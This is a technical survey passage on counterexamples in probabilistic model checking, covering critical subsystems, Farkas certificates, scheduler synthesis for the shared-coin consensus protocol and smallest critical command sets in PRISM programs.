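*Counterexamples for Expected Rewards on Discrete-time Markov Chains* (Quatmann, 2014) analyses a more detailed protocol. The sender spends one time unit checking whether the channel is free, which it is with probability 0.9. If the channel is busy, the sender either waits four units and then chooses again, with probability 0.75, or checks the channel again. A successful transmission takes three units and a lost one eight, and the sender gives up after three losses. The average time is 7.991 units, which violates the requirement of less than 7. A subsystem with six of the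 model's twelve states already has an average time of 7.364 units. These states cover the first two transmissions and the busy channel before the first one.

The busy state deserves the engineer's attention because each visit adds an average of 12 units of cost before the sender checks again. Without the busy state before the first transmission, the rest of the model reaches an average cost of only 5.99, so every critical subsystem contains that state.

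Quatmann and colleagues also define critical reward subsystems, which keep all states and transitions but set the cost of unselected states to zero. These subsystems show where the cost arises without hiding any behaviour, but they don't help with the three-state channel, because only its sending state has a cost.

A subsystem cannot refute a lower bound on expected cost, such as "at least 1.1 attempts", because that would require an upper limit on the cost of everything it leaves out. The translation used for probabilities does not help, since, as Quatmann notes, an average has no complementary event.

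### Finding the costly part

The mixed-integer linear program for smallest critical subsystems needs only small changes. Each state's variable now stands for the expected cost from that state inside the subsystem. The constraint that caps this variable at the weighted average over the state's successors now adds the state's own cost to that average, and the variable's upper bound is now the expected cost in the full model instead of 1.

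Quatmann and colleagues compared this method with a local path search and a best-first search, both of which favour states with a high expected cost. One test was the expected time that the Crowds protocol takes to deliver its messages, with the bound at half the true value. The table gives the number of states in each subsystem and the computing time:

| States in the model | Exact method, up to one hour | Exact method, stopped early | Path search | Best-first search |
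|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,563 | 109 (13 s) | 109 (1 s) | 161 (0.1 s) | 292 (0.2 s) |
| 352,535 | 972, not proven smallest | 1,293 (36 s) | 2,447 (79 s) | 3,780 (2.5 s) |
| 2,464,168 | 1,820, not proven smallest | 2,478 (241 s) | 5,208 (1,573 s) | 10,578 (10 s) |
| 10,633,591 | out of memory | out of memory | no result within the hour | 23,386 (195 s) |

On the middle two models, stopping the exact method early took less time than the path search and gave subsystems about half the size. The path search sometimes did better on a different protocol, for a self-stabilising ring of processes. Only the best-first search handled the largest model. Unlike the directed search on the airbag controller, it needs the whole model and its expected costs beforehand.

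### Limits on the total cost of a run

Individual runs can differ greatly from the average, so a requirement may instead limit the probability that something happens within a given budget. For example, the probability that the channel breaks before the sender has used three units of energy must be at most p. The violation is again a set of paths, but each path must now be probable and also stay within the budget.

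This makes the search much harder. Suppose the model distinguishes the first attempt from the second. An attempt fails harmlessly with a timeout with probability 0.05, using four units of energy, or with an immediate error report with probability 0.03, using one unit. A breaking attempt also uses one unit. Dijkstra's algorithm would keep only the path to the second attempt through the timeout, because it is more probable, but that path is already over the energy budget. The algorithm discards the path through the error report, which breaks the channel after two units with probability 0.03 · 0.02 = 0.0006.

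A correct search has to keep every path to a state unless another path to that state has both lower cost and higher probability, and the number of such paths can double at each step. Han and colleagues identify the task as the constrained shortest path problem, which is NP-complete even with a single kind of cost. Step limits are an easy special case because every step has the same cost. If costs are whole numbers, a program can keep one path for each state and each total cost so far. The running time then grows with the value of the cost limit, so a limit of one million may require a million entries per state.

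In *Stochastic Bounded Model Checking*, Braitling, Wimmer and colleagues (2013) extend solver-based path search to models with bounded rewards. They suggest applying it to the energy consumption of autonomous embedded systems.

### Requirements inside requirements

A requirement can nest one probability inside another, for example that at most one run in a hundred reaches a state from which the message has less than an even chance of arriving. A model checker first computes the probability of delivery from each state and labels the states where it is below 0.5. Here it is 0.978 from the sending state, 1 from the delivered state and 0 from the broken state, so only the broken state gets the label. The outer part is then an ordinary bound on the probability of reaching a labelled state. The path from sending to broken has probability 0.02, which exceeds the bound of 0.01.

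This path is a counterexample only for a reader who accepts the label, so the label needs its own evidence. This is easy to provide for the broken state, because the system can never leave it. In a larger network, the outer paths may end in many different labelled states, each of which may need its own set of paths as evidence. If the outer requirement is a lower bound, the failing runs are those that never reach a labelled state, and every state on them needs evidence that the label does not apply to it. Each further level of nesting adds another layer of evidence.

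A plain list of paths or a regular expression cannot include this inner evidence. A single critical subsystem can be misleading, because removing states changes the inner probabilities. For example, the subsystem with only the sending and broken states contains no delivery. If the inner probabilities are recomputed there, the sending state has a delivery probability of 0, so the chain starts in a labelled state and violates the requirement with probability 1. The same would happen with a perfect channel if its delivered state were removed. The subsystem therefore has to keep the labels from the full model, and each label needs separate evidence. For ordinary branching-time requirements, which describe the possible futures of each state, Han and colleagues point to trees of paths, annotated paths and proof-like counterexamples.

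### Behaviour that never ends

Now let the sender transmit an endless stream of messages, returning to the sending state after each delivery. Each message breaks the channel with probability 1/46, so the sender delivers 45 messages on average and then stops for good. Suppose we require that deliveries stop for good with probability at most 0.5. The true probability is 1, but the sequence of deliveries and failures in a finite prefix of a run is never enough to show that deliveries have stopped for good.

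Requirements of this kind are called omega-regular. As in the Crowds example, the first step is to combine the chain with an automaton, which reads each state as the chain enters it. For this requirement the automaton needs only two states, one for "just delivered" and one for everything else. It accepts a run that visits the first state finitely often and the second infinitely often. The combined model is also a Markov chain, whose states pair a channel state with an automaton state.

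Once a finite chain enters a bottom component, it keeps returning to every state in it, so it is enough to check which states each bottom component contains. The broken state forms a component without "just delivered", so the automaton accepts every run that enters it. The probability that deliveries stop for good is therefore the probability of reaching this component, and all the earlier methods apply. In an MDP, end components take the place of bottom components. An end component is a part of the model that some scheduler can stay in for ever.

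Jansen explains that the automaton must be deterministic, with only one possible move for each state it reads. Otherwise the combined model would contain choices made neither by chance nor by a scheduler. A deterministic automaton can be exponentially larger than a nondeterministic one for the same requirement.

The channel breaks during the first 31 messages with probability only 0.494, so a set of paths that refutes the bound of 0.5 must include runs that deliver at least 31 messages before the channel breaks. The critical subsystem is the whole three-state chain.

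A subsystem for endless behaviour must also keep the accepting component intact. A channel that never breaks, delivers with probability 0.9 and retries with probability 0.1 will deliver infinitely many messages with probability 1. If a subsystem leaves out the retry, it loses a tenth of the remaining probability with each message, and the probability of delivering for ever falls to 0. This is why Wimmer and colleagues require the transition probabilities inside an accepting component to add up to 1 in every state.

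## Randomised consensus: schedulers and certificates

In a consensus protocol, several processes start with their own values and have to agree on one of them. The processes run at different speeds, and no probability distribution governs which of them moves next. The protocol has to work for every order of moves, so researchers assume that an adversary that can see the whole state of the system chooses which process moves next. Against such an adversary, no protocol without random choices can guarantee agreement if processes may crash. James Aspnes and Maurice Herlihy published a randomised protocol in 1990 that relies on a shared coin, a procedure meant to give all the processes the same random result.

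The N processes share a counter that starts at 0. Each process tosses its own fair coin, adds 1 to the counter for heads or subtracts 1 for tails, and then reads the counter. It decides on heads if the value is at least K · N, decides on tails if the value is at most −K · N, and otherwise tosses again.

With two processes and K = 4, the limits are 8 and −8. Suppose process 2 has tossed tails, and the adversary delays its subtraction while process 1 runs alone. If the counter reaches 8, process 1 decides on heads. The adversary then lets process 2 move, the counter drops to 7, and process 2 has to keep tossing. A fair random walk from 7 reaches −8 before 8 with probability 1/16, and then the two processes disagree. If the adversary had stopped process 2 just before it read the counter, process 2 would have read 8 and also decided on heads.

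A requirement that the processes disagree with probability at most p has to hold against every adversary. The protocol is therefore an MDP, the adversary is its scheduler, and a counterexample consists of a scheduler together with a path set or critical subsystem of the induced chain. The same is true if the scheduler is a learned policy. Path sets work poorly here. From 7, process 2 needs at least 15 more tosses to reach −8, so no path from there has a probability above 2⁻¹⁵. Collecting even half of the 1/16 probability of reaching −8 takes more than 4,000 paths, although the whole model has only 528 states.

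### Which scheduler to show

Remembering the past or picking actions at random doesn't help a scheduler reach a target. Once the system is in a given state, the past has no influence on what can still happen. Picking at random between two actions gives an average of their results, which is never better than the better one. For any MDP with finitely many states, some memoryless deterministic scheduler, which always picks the same action in the same state, reaches the target with the highest possible probability. A counterexample can therefore specify its scheduler by listing one action per state.

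The list cannot be made by picking just any action that looks best in each state. For example, in a case from Wimmer and colleagues, the chain starts in s1, the target is s3, and the bound is 0.6.

| State | Action | Leads to, with probability |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | a | s2 (0.7), s4 (0.3) |
| s2 | a | s5 (1) |
| s2 | b | s3 (0.7), s2 (0.3) |
| s4 | a | s5 (1) |
| s5 | a | s2 (1) |
| s5 | b | s3 (0.5), s6 (0.5) |
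| s6 | a | s4 (0.5), s7 (0.5) |
| s7 | a | s7 (1) |

A scheduler that picks b in s2 reaches s3 from there with probability 1. Picking a in s5 leads back to s2, so the best probability from s5 is also 1. Action a in s2 therefore also leads to a state with probability 1, but a scheduler that picks a in both states moves between s2 and s5 forever and never reaches the target. An optimal scheduler has to pick actions that make progress towards the target as well as preserve the best probability.

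The example contains a slip that illustrates the same point. Wimmer and colleagues call the scheduler that picks b in both s2 and s5 the most harmful, with a probability of 0.9, but a scheduler that picks b in s2 and a in s5 reaches s3 with probability 1.

For the bound 0.6, the states s1, s2 and s3, with action b in s2, form a smallest critical subsystem and reach the target with probability 0.7. The scheduler's choice in s5 doesn't matter because s5 is not in the subsystem.

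The most harmful scheduler can lead to a needlessly large counterexample. Suppose the initial state offers two actions. One reaches the bad state directly with probability 0.6 and otherwise never reaches it. The other passes through ten intermediate states and then reaches the bad state with certainty. If the bound is 0.5, the most harmful scheduler takes the long route, and its critical subsystem has twelve states, while the direct route needs only two. A program that first computes the worst scheduler and then shrinks the induced chain will miss the smaller counterexample, so an exact method has to choose the scheduler and the states together.

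### Choosing actions and blocking loops

Wimmer and colleagues extend their mixed-integer linear program for Markov chains in this way. Besides x(s), which marks the chosen states, and p(s), their probability of reaching the target, it now has a variable c(s, a) for each state and action, which is 1 if the scheduler picks a in s and 0 otherwise. In every chosen state except the targets, exactly one of these variables must be 1. The cap on p(s) becomes

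p(s) ≤ (1 − c(s, a)) + the average of p over the successors of s under a

for every action a. If the scheduler picks a, the first term vanishes and the cap works as it does for a chain. If it does not, the right-hand side is at least 1 and the constraint has no effect.

The loop between s2 and s5 allows a wrong solution. If the scheduler picks a in both states, the constraints are p(s2) ≤ p(s5) and p(s5) ≤ p(s2), so the solver can set both to 1 even though the chain never reaches the target from either state. Deleting the states that cannot reach the target, as for a Markov chain, does not prevent this, because s2 and s5 do reach it under other schedulers.

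The additional constraints concern states from which some scheduler can circle for ever without losing probability, which in the example are s1, s2, s4 and s5. State s6 is not among them because each visit to it moves to s7 with probability 1/2. The solver assigns each of the four states a number. If the chosen action in such a state leads only to other states of this kind, the state must select a transition to a chosen state with a higher number. The numbers rise along the selected transitions, so these transitions cannot form a cycle and must end at a state whose chosen action can leave the four states. If the scheduler chose action a in both s2 and s5, each state's number would have to be higher than the other's, so the solver must reject this scheduler. For Markov chains, similar constraints only speed up the search, but for MDPs the result would be wrong without them.

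### Evidence that a simple program can check

A critical subsystem shows where the problem lies, but confirming that it breaks the bound still requires solving a system of equations, as the model checker did. Model checkers are complicated programs and have contained bugs. Certifying algorithms address this by also returning data that a much simpler program can use to check each answer.

Funke, Jantsch and Baier developed certificates for MDPs in *Farkas certificates and minimal witnesses for probabilistic reachability constraints* (2019). They assume that, under every scheduler, a run ends in the target or a dead end with probability 1. If the model does not satisfy this, a program first merges each region where a scheduler could stay forever into a single state. A Farkas certificate is a list of numbers that satisfies one of four sets of inequalities, depending on the claim.

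| Claim about the probability of reaching the target | Numbers | Condition in every state | Final condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every scheduler gives at least λ | z(s) for each state | z(s) ≤ the average of z after each action | z(initial state) ≥ λ |
| Every scheduler gives at most λ | z(s) for each state | z(s) ≥ the average of z after each action | z(initial state) ≤ λ |
| Some scheduler gives at least λ | y(s, a) ≥ 0 for each state and action | outflow ≤ inflow | flow into the target ≥ λ |
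| Some scheduler gives at most λ | y(s, a) ≥ 0 for each state and action | outflow ≥ inflow | flow into the target ≤ λ |

In the averages, the target counts as 1 and the dead end as 0. The condition for "every scheduler gives at least λ" means that the value z of a run's current state does not fall on average, whichever action the scheduler picks. The run eventually reaches the target or the dead end, and its average value is then the probability of reaching the target. This probability must therefore be at least z(initial state). Conversely, if the claim is true, the lowest possible probabilities of reaching the target from each state form a certificate.

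The numbers y(s, a) describe a flow in which one unit enters at the initial state. A state's outflow is the sum of y(s, a) over its actions, and its inflow is what arrives from other states, plus the one unit if it is the initial state. If no state's outflow exceeds its inflow and at least λ arrives in the target, a scheduler that picks actions in proportion to y reaches the target with probability at least λ. Conversely, if a scheduler reaches the target with probability at least λ, the expected number of times it uses each action in each state is a certificate.

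Farkas' lemma, a result from 1902, links the two kinds of list. It states that a system of inequalities Az ≤ b has a solution z ≥ 0 exactly when there is no y ≥ 0 for which yA ≥ 0 and yb < 0. One direction holds because, if both z and y existed, multiplying Az ≤ b by y would make yAz negative, but yA and z have no negative entries. Some scheduler stays below λ exactly when no z proves that every scheduler gives at least λ. By the lemma, a y then exists, so false claims also have checkable certificates.

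For the shared coin, with disagreement as the target, a flow y refutes an upper bound by proving that some adversary exceeds it. A certificate z proves that every scheduler reaches the target with probability at least λ. It therefore refutes a different kind of requirement, for example that some controller can keep the risk of a crash below λ.

### The non-zero entries mark a critical subsystem

The nine-state chain from the first section offers no choices, so "some scheduler" and "every scheduler" mean the same thing there, and both kinds of certificate apply. Its target is s3 and its dead end is s8. Let z be 5/12 for s0, 2/3 for s1, 1/3 for s2 and 0 for s4, s5, s6 and s7. The conditions are:

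| State | z | Average of z after one step |
|---|---|---|
| s0 | 5/12 | 0.5 · 2/3 + 0.25 · 1/3 + 0.25 · 0 = 5/12 |
| s1 | 2/3 | 0.5 · 1/3 + 0.5 · 1 = 2/3 |
| s2 | 1/3 | 0.5 · 2/3 + 0.5 · 0 = 1/3 |
| s4 | 0 | 0.7 · 2/3 + 0.3 · 1 = 23/30 |
| s5 | 0 | 0 |
| s6 | 0 | 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 0 = 0.5 |
| s7 | 0 | 0 |

Each z is at most the average next to it, and 5/12 is greater than 0.4, which proves that the chain violates the bound 0.4. The check took a few multiplications and no equation solving.

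The states with non-zero entries are s0, s1 and s2, which together with the target form the smallest critical subsystem for this bound. Funke and colleagues prove that the non-zero entries of any certificate with no negative entries mark a subsystem that still reaches the target with probability at least λ, and that every such subsystem has a certificate that is zero outside it.

A state with z = 0 contributes nothing to any state's average. Replacing it with a dead end, which also counts as 0, leaves the inequalities of all other states unchanged, so the remaining numbers are a certificate for the subsystem. Conversely, the probabilities inside a subsystem give a certificate for the full system if every omitted state is assigned 0. The omitted states satisfy their inequalities because 0 is never greater than an average of non-negative numbers.

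A flow identifies the same subsystem using different numbers, the expected visits to each state within the subsystem. These are y = 1 for s0, 5/6 for s1 and 2/3 for s2. State s1 receives 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 2/3 = 5/6, s2 receives 0.25 · 1 + 0.5 · 5/6 = 2/3, and the target receives 0.5 · 5/6 = 5/12. The other states pass on no flow.

Finding a smallest critical subsystem thus means finding a certificate with as many zeros as possible. The certificates for a given λ form a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, and at least one certificate with the most zeros lies at a corner. For flows in an MDP, such a corner uses exactly one action in each state it includes, so it directly gives a memoryless deterministic scheduler.

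A subsystem that supports a claim about every scheduler must keep all actions of the states it contains. Any action that led to an omitted state leads to the dead end instead. Without this rule, one could delete the adversary's least harmful options and wrongly conclude that harm is unavoidable. Funke and colleagues believe they were the first to consider subsystems for claims about every scheduler.

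Rounding can also invalidate a certificate. Rounded to three decimals, the entries for the nine-state chain are 0.417, 0.667 and 0.333. The average after s0 is then 0.41675, slightly less than 0.417, so the check fails. The less accurate values 0.41, 0.66 and 0.33 pass exactly, and 0.41 still exceeds the bound. A certificate need not contain the true probabilities, so its numbers can be chosen to survive rounding. However, solvers tend to return points on the boundary of the polytope, where rounding can make the check fail. The checker in SWITSS, a tool by Jantsch, Harder and colleagues (2020) for computing these certificates and subsystems, therefore accepts a small tolerance. Strictly speaking, a list that passes only with a tolerance proves nothing, and Jantsch and colleagues planned to look for certificates that pass without one.

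### Repeated linear programs

Adding binary variables turns the search for a certificate with the most zeros into a mixed-integer linear program. For Markov chains, this is the program that Wimmer and colleagues had used. For "some scheduler" on an MDP, it is a new program with the constraint y(s, a) ≤ M · x, where x is 1 if the subsystem contains the pair (s, a) and M is an upper bound on the entries of y. Loops like the one between s2 and s5 cause no problems, because flow that circulates there never reaches the target.

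One could instead list all the corners and pick the one with the most zeros, but Funke and colleagues found that the available software could not handle many states. If the chain's graph is a tree, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. A program works from the leaves upwards and stores, for each state and each number k, the highest probability that a subsystem with k states below it can achieve. Branches share no states, so the program only has to decide how to divide k between them. Simon Jantsch, Jakob Piribauer and Christel Baier proved in 2021 that the problem remains NP-hard for chains of bounded width under the usual measures of how close a graph is to a tree. They also described an algorithm that works block by block along a tree-like division of the model, and it outperformed other methods on some models with narrow divisions.

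For general models, Funke and colleagues propose a heuristic that solves only ordinary linear programs. It first finds the certificate whose entries have the smallest sum. It then solves the problem again with weighted entries. Each entry's weight is 1 divided by its previous value, or a very large number if that value was 0. Small entries therefore get large weights, which pushes them towards 0. The heuristic repeats this reweighting a few times.

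On the nine-state chain with λ = 0.4, this can be done by hand. The sum for z is smallest with 0.4 for s0, 0.65 for s1, 0.3 for s2 and 0 for the rest, so the first round already finds the smallest subsystem. In the flow version, the first round spreads the flow over s0, s1, s2, s4, s5 and s6, which with the target makes seven states. The second round drops s5 and s6, and the result stays at five states from then on, one more than necessary. The flow version keeps s4 because a run that goes there reaches the target in fewer visits.

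Funke and colleagues likewise found that the two versions gave different results on larger chains. The version with z did better on Crowds, while the version with y did better on a file-transfer protocol with bounded retransmission. They could not predict which version would do better. Raising λ also sometimes produced a smaller subsystem, which is odd because any subsystem for a higher λ also works for a lower one.

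Jantsch and colleagues improved the choice of initial weights. Instead of equal weights, SWITSS can start with 1 divided by the expected number of visits to a state (for y), or by the probability of reaching the target from it (for z). States that are rarely visited or unlikely to reach the target then have large weights from the start. On the nine-state chain, the flow version with these weights reaches five states in the first round instead of the second. In their experiments, the new weights improved the results on both Markov chains and usually reduced the number of rounds.

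### Sizes and times

Funke and colleagues tested the shared coin with two processes and K = 4, using a target that the protocol reaches with probability 1 under every scheduler. A subsystem that must reach the target with probability at least λ under every scheduler grows towards the whole model as λ approaches 1, because it has to account for every order of moves. If it only has to do so under one scheduler, it can be much smaller even for high λ, since it can leave out the orders that scheduler avoids.

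The exact method solved all the "every scheduler" cases within its 30-minute limit but none of the "some scheduler" cases, even though the model has only 528 states. The constant M is a likely reason. A process running alone needs 64 tosses on average to take the counter from 0 to a limit, and each toss comes with two more moves, so M is at least 192, whereas the corresponding constant for z is 1. When the solver first ignores the whole-number requirement, it can count a state that the run visits once as only 1/192 of a state, so the result is almost no guide to how many states are necessary.

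The heuristic took less than five minutes on every MDP tested. Its subsystems were at least as small as the best ones the exact method had found, except for the shared coin with "some scheduler", where the exact method had found smaller subsystems even though it had not finished.

SWITSS ran on larger models, with a limit of 20 minutes for each call to the solver:

| Model | Type | States | Longest time for five rounds | Exact method |
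|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared coin, 2 processes, K = 6 | MDP | 786 | 3.5 s | not finished |
| CSMA, stations sharing a data channel | MDP | 66,720 | 513 s | not finished |
| Crowds, 5 honest members, 8 sessions | chain | 27,849 | 192 s | not finished |
| Bounded retransmission, 1,024 chunks | chain | 31,749 | 366 s | not finished |

The CSMA model has only 70 more state-action pairs than states, so its scheduler has hardly any choices. On the shared coin, where the scheduler has many choices, the new starting weights did worse than equal weights in the "some scheduler" case. The exact method never finished here, so nobody knows how far the heuristic's subsystems are from the smallest ones. On smaller models where the exact method did finish, the heuristic came close.

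The heuristic's running time does not depend on λ, whereas the path searches in COMICS slow down as the bound rises. On a smaller retransmission model with 15,875 states, one search ended with an error and the other ran out of memory at the higher bounds, while the heuristic used less than 200 megabytes. Funke and colleagues also recomputed the probabilities of their subsystems with PRISM. The probability missed λ in fewer than 0.5% of the cases, always by less than 10⁻⁸, which they attribute to rounding.

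### Several requirements at once

A system often has to meet several requirements at once, such as reaching its goal with probability at least 0.9 and running into an error with probability at most 0.2. Even if each requirement can be met separately, there may be no scheduler that meets both. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and Klüppelholz, 2024) extends Farkas certificates to such combinations.

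The certificate for "some scheduler meets all the bounds" is still a single flow, but the flow into each target must now be at least the bound for that target. The opposite claim, that every scheduler meets at least one of several bounds, is harder to certify. Suppose a state offers action a, which leads to target G1, and action b, which leads to target G2. Under every scheduler, at least one of the two targets has probability at least 0.5, but neither target reaches 0.5 under every scheduler, so no single-target certificate exists. The new certificate therefore adds a weight for each target. If both weights are 1, a run's score is 1 when it reaches either target, and the expected score is 1 under every scheduler. A scheduler that stayed below 0.5 for both targets would have an expected score below 1, so no such scheduler exists. In general, the certificate consists of the weights and a list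 like z for the weighted score.

The same two actions show that memoryless deterministic schedulers are no longer enough, because a scheduler must choose its action at random to reach G1 and G2 with probability 0.5 each. If the system can also stay somewhere for ever, random choices without memory may not suffice either. Suppose a scheduler should remain in a region with probability 1/4 and leave with probability 3/4. If it leaves with a fixed positive probability at each visit, it will eventually leave with probability 1, and if that fixed probability is zero, it will never leave.

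Baier and colleagues solve this with one bit of memory. On entering the region, the scheduler tosses a biased coin and records whether to stay or leave. If it is to leave, it must also use the exits in the right proportions. In their example, a region has two states and the run enters at the first. One third of the departures should be from the first state and two thirds from the second. The scheduler leaves the first state with probability 1/6 at each visit and the second with probability 2/5. In each round, 1/6 of the runs leave from the first state, 5/6 · 2/5 = 1/3 leave from the second, and the other half start another round, so the departures have the required ratio of one to two. A program can find such probabilities for any region by solving linear equations. For requirements to avoid certain states forever, the scheduler must also record which sets of states the run has visited, and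 this record can grow exponentially with the number of requirements.

Subsystems remain valid evidence only if all the bounds are lower bounds. Adding states back can only raise the probability of reaching a target, which could break an upper bound. The method therefore rewrites "an error with probability at most 0.2" as "no error with probability at least 0.8". Baier and colleagues also cover long-run average rewards. For these, a run that enters an omitted state collects the worst possible reward from then on, so leaving out a state can never improve the average.

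The experiments included the shared coin with two requirements and five pairs of bounds for each model. The solver's time limit was five minutes per subsystem.

| K | States in the model | Some scheduler meets both bounds: states in the best subsystem | Every scheduler meets at least one: states in the subsystem | Average time for "every" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 400 | 42 to 51, never finished | 106 to 177 | 2.3 s |
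| 4 | 528 | 60 to 68, never finished | 153 to 233 | 11.5 s |
| 5 | 656 | 77 to 85, never finished | 185 to 281 | 18.6 s |

Each certificate took about 0.03 seconds to compute, and turning it into a scheduler took less than 0.1 seconds. Finding a small subsystem is the slow part, and "some scheduler" is again the harder case. Subsystem sizes also vary widely between models. For a model of how devices obtain IP addresses, less than 1% of the states were enough for "every scheduler". For the dining philosophers, a standard problem about processes that compete for shared resources, the subsystem was the whole model, so it was no help in explaining the violation.

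An algorithm that has to certify its answer whether or not the claim holds may need to solve two linear programs, one for the claim and one for its opposite. The second program took little time compared with building the model, which took up to 72 seconds in the Python prototype. The model checker Storm answered most of the same queries in less than 0.1 seconds, but without a certificate.

### Endless behaviour

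For requirements about endless behaviour, a scheduler must steer the run into an end component where it can meet the requirement. Wimmer and colleagues extended their program to this case in 2014. There can be exponentially many end components, so they let the solver choose suitable ones along with the subsystem instead of listing them all first. The scheduler needs the automaton that tracks the requirement as its memory, because it may pick different actions in the same system state depending on the automaton's state.

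*Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and colleagues, 2025) makes every step of the calculation checkable and allows several such requirements at once. The program combines the model with one automaton per requirement, finds the maximal end components, determines which requirements a scheduler can meet together in each, and merges each component into a single state. The remaining problem is one of reaching targets, which the 2024 certificates cover.

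To certify an end component, the program picks one of its states as the root and gives every state in the component two numbers, both 0 for the root. Every other state has an action that stays inside the component and may lead to a state with a lower first number, so every state can reach the root. Every other state also has a predecessor in the component with a lower second number, so the root can reach every state. A third list of numbers proves that the components cannot be larger. It gives a number to each component, and to each state outside all components, such that every action that leaves one of them may lead to another with a lower number. No scheduler can therefore circle among them for ever. A simple graph search produces all three lists.

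Proving that a component cannot meet several requirements together is harder. For example, one requirement might be that the run visits a certain state infinitely often, and another that it visits the state only finitely often. A scheduler can meet either one after entering the component, but not both in the same run. The certificate has to rule out every combination of ways to meet the requirements, so its size can grow exponentially with the number of requirements. Deciding whether a suitable end component exists is NP-complete, so in general there is unlikely to be a short certificate that none exists.

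The new tool calculates with exact fractions, which removes the rounding problem, and all of its certificates passed their checks. For about 88% of 167 benchmark MDPs, certifying the end components added less than 25% to the time for finding them. For the rest, mainly models with more than 15 million states or very many components, the time almost doubled or the program hit its ten-minute limit. For complete queries, certification often took at most twice as long as the calculation without it, but a few queries took far longer.

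The subsystems are as small as possible for "every scheduler" claims. They may not be for "some scheduler" claims, because merging makes the subsystem include all or none of each component, when part of one might be enough. Baier and colleagues give an exact formulation for this case but had not implemented it.

For Markov chains, the automaton can also be unambiguous instead of deterministic. An unambiguous automaton may have several possible moves for the same input, as long as at most one way of processing each run leads to acceptance. The probabilities of the alternatives can therefore be added without counting any run twice. Unambiguous automata can be exponentially smaller than deterministic ones.

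The test case was a protocol by Ted Herman in which seven processes in a ring pass tokens around until only one token is left. The requirement was that the ring reaches this stable state and has seven tokens exactly k steps earlier. A deterministic automaton has to keep track of the last k steps, so its size doubles each time k increases by one. For k = 12, the deterministic automaton had 4,098 states and the unambiguous one had 14. The protocol's Markov chain has only 128 states. With unambiguous automata, the program found smallest subsystems for nine of the twelve values of k from 3 to 14, in less than seven minutes each. With deterministic automata, it found them for three values. For k = 13 and 14, the software that translates requirements into automata did not find a small unambiguous automaton, and both methods ran out of time.

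## Network protocols written as programs: smallest sets of commands

Critical subsystems and certificates refer to the states of a model, but engineers usually write a short program from which the model checker generates those states. The shared coin for two processes with K = 4 has 528 states, but its program has 14 commands. A repair means changing some of those commands, so an engineer needs to know which ones cause the violation. Wimmer, Jansen and colleagues (2015), in *High-Level Counterexamples for Probabilistic Automata*, therefore search for the smallest set of commands that still violates the bound.

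### Guarded commands

Dehnert, Jansen and colleagues (2014), in *Fast Debugging of PRISM Models*, use a small example in the language of the model checker PRISM. A system flips a coin and then processes some data. With longer variable names, it reads:

```
module coin
  flipped : [0..1] init 0;
  heads   : [0..1] init 0;
  [flip]  flipped=0 -> 0.5:(flipped'=1)&(heads'=1) + 0.5:(flipped'=1)&(heads'=0);
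  [reset] flipped=1 & heads=0 -> 1:(flipped'=0);
  [proc]  flipped=1 -> 0.99:(flipped'=1) + 0.01:(heads'=1);
endmodule

module processor
  done : [0..1] init 0;
  [proc]  done=0 -> 1:(done'=1);
  [loop]  done=1 -> 1:(done'=1);
  [reset] true -> 1:(done'=0);
endmodule
```

Each command starts with an action name in square brackets. The condition before the arrow, called the guard, determines when the command can run. One or more branches follow the arrow, each giving a probability and new values for some variables. A state of the model is a combination of values for all the variables.

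If two modules both use an action name, they have to perform that action together. The command [proc] can run only when both guards hold, that is, when the coin has been flipped and the data is still unprocessed. Both updates then happen in one step, and the probabilities of their branches multiply. The actions flip and loop each belong to one module, which performs them alone. Merging the two modules therefore gives a program with four commands:

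| Command | When it can run | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| flip | the coin is unflipped | heads or tails, with probability 0.5 each |
| reset | the coin shows tails | back to the start |
| proc | the coin is flipped and the data unprocessed | processes the data and, with probability 0.01, also turns the coin to heads |
| loop | the data is processed | none |

If several commands can run in the same state, a scheduler picks one, so the model is an MDP.

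A command produces a transition in every state where its guard holds. Here [proc] can run in two states, one with heads and one with tails. In larger programs a command can produce thousands of transitions. One of the wireless LAN programs that Wimmer and colleagues tested has 78 commands, 96,420 states and 204,744 transitions, an average of more than 2,600 per command.

### Working out the smallest set by hand

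A set of commands is critical if the program with only those commands still breaks the bound under some scheduler. If no remaining command can run in a state, the system stays there forever. A smallest critical command set has the fewest commands of any critical set.

Suppose the probability of ending with processed data and the coin on heads must be at most 0.5. At the start only flip can run, and only proc can process the data, so every critical set contains both. With these two commands, the coin lands on heads with probability 0.5 and stays there. It lands on tails with probability 0.5, and processing then turns it to heads with probability 0.01. The total is 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.01 = 0.505, which exceeds the bound, so flip and proc form the smallest critical set.

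If the bound is 0.6, flip and proc are no longer enough. Adding loop changes nothing. Adding reset lets the scheduler go back to the start whenever the coin shows tails and flip again until it shows heads, so the probability rises to 1. The smallest set is then flip, reset and proc.

In the program with two modules, each joint action counts as two commands, so the set for the bound 0.5 has three of the six commands. Testing such a set by deleting the other commands can add new behaviour to the program, because a PRISM module takes part in an action only if one of its commands has that action's name. For example, if an engineer deletes the processor's reset command, the coin can reset alone. Dehnert and colleagues avoid this by letting each module keep its list of actions, so an action without a partner can never run. Replacing a command's guard with "false" instead of deleting the command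 has the same effect.

### One variable per command

Wimmer and colleagues find a smallest critical command set with a mixed-integer linear program, which they first published in 2013. It keeps the variables p(s) and c(s, a) from their program for MDPs, where c(s, a) is 1 if the scheduler picks action a in state s. The cost no longer depends on the number of states. Instead, each command has a variable x, which is 1 if the set contains the command, and the solver minimises

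−½ · p(initial state) + the sum of all x

A further constraint links the commands to the model. The scheduler can use a transition only if the set contains every command that produced it. In the merged example, this gives

- c(heads, proc) ≤ x(proc)
- c(tails, proc) ≤ x(proc)

and similar constraints for the other transitions. Once the solver has paid 1 for proc, it can use proc in every state at no extra cost. In the program with two modules, both commands named proc would limit each of these transitions. For the bound 0.5, the optimal solution has x = 1 for flip and proc, p(initial state) = 0.505 and an objective of 2 − 0.2525 = 1.7475.

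Although the result is a small set of commands, the solver still needs variables for all the states and transitions. For a program with 38 commands and 7,958 states, Wimmer and colleagues needed 15,977 variables and 46,882 constraints. They also proved that deciding whether at most k commands are enough to violate the bound is NP-complete.

### Simplifying the commands that remain

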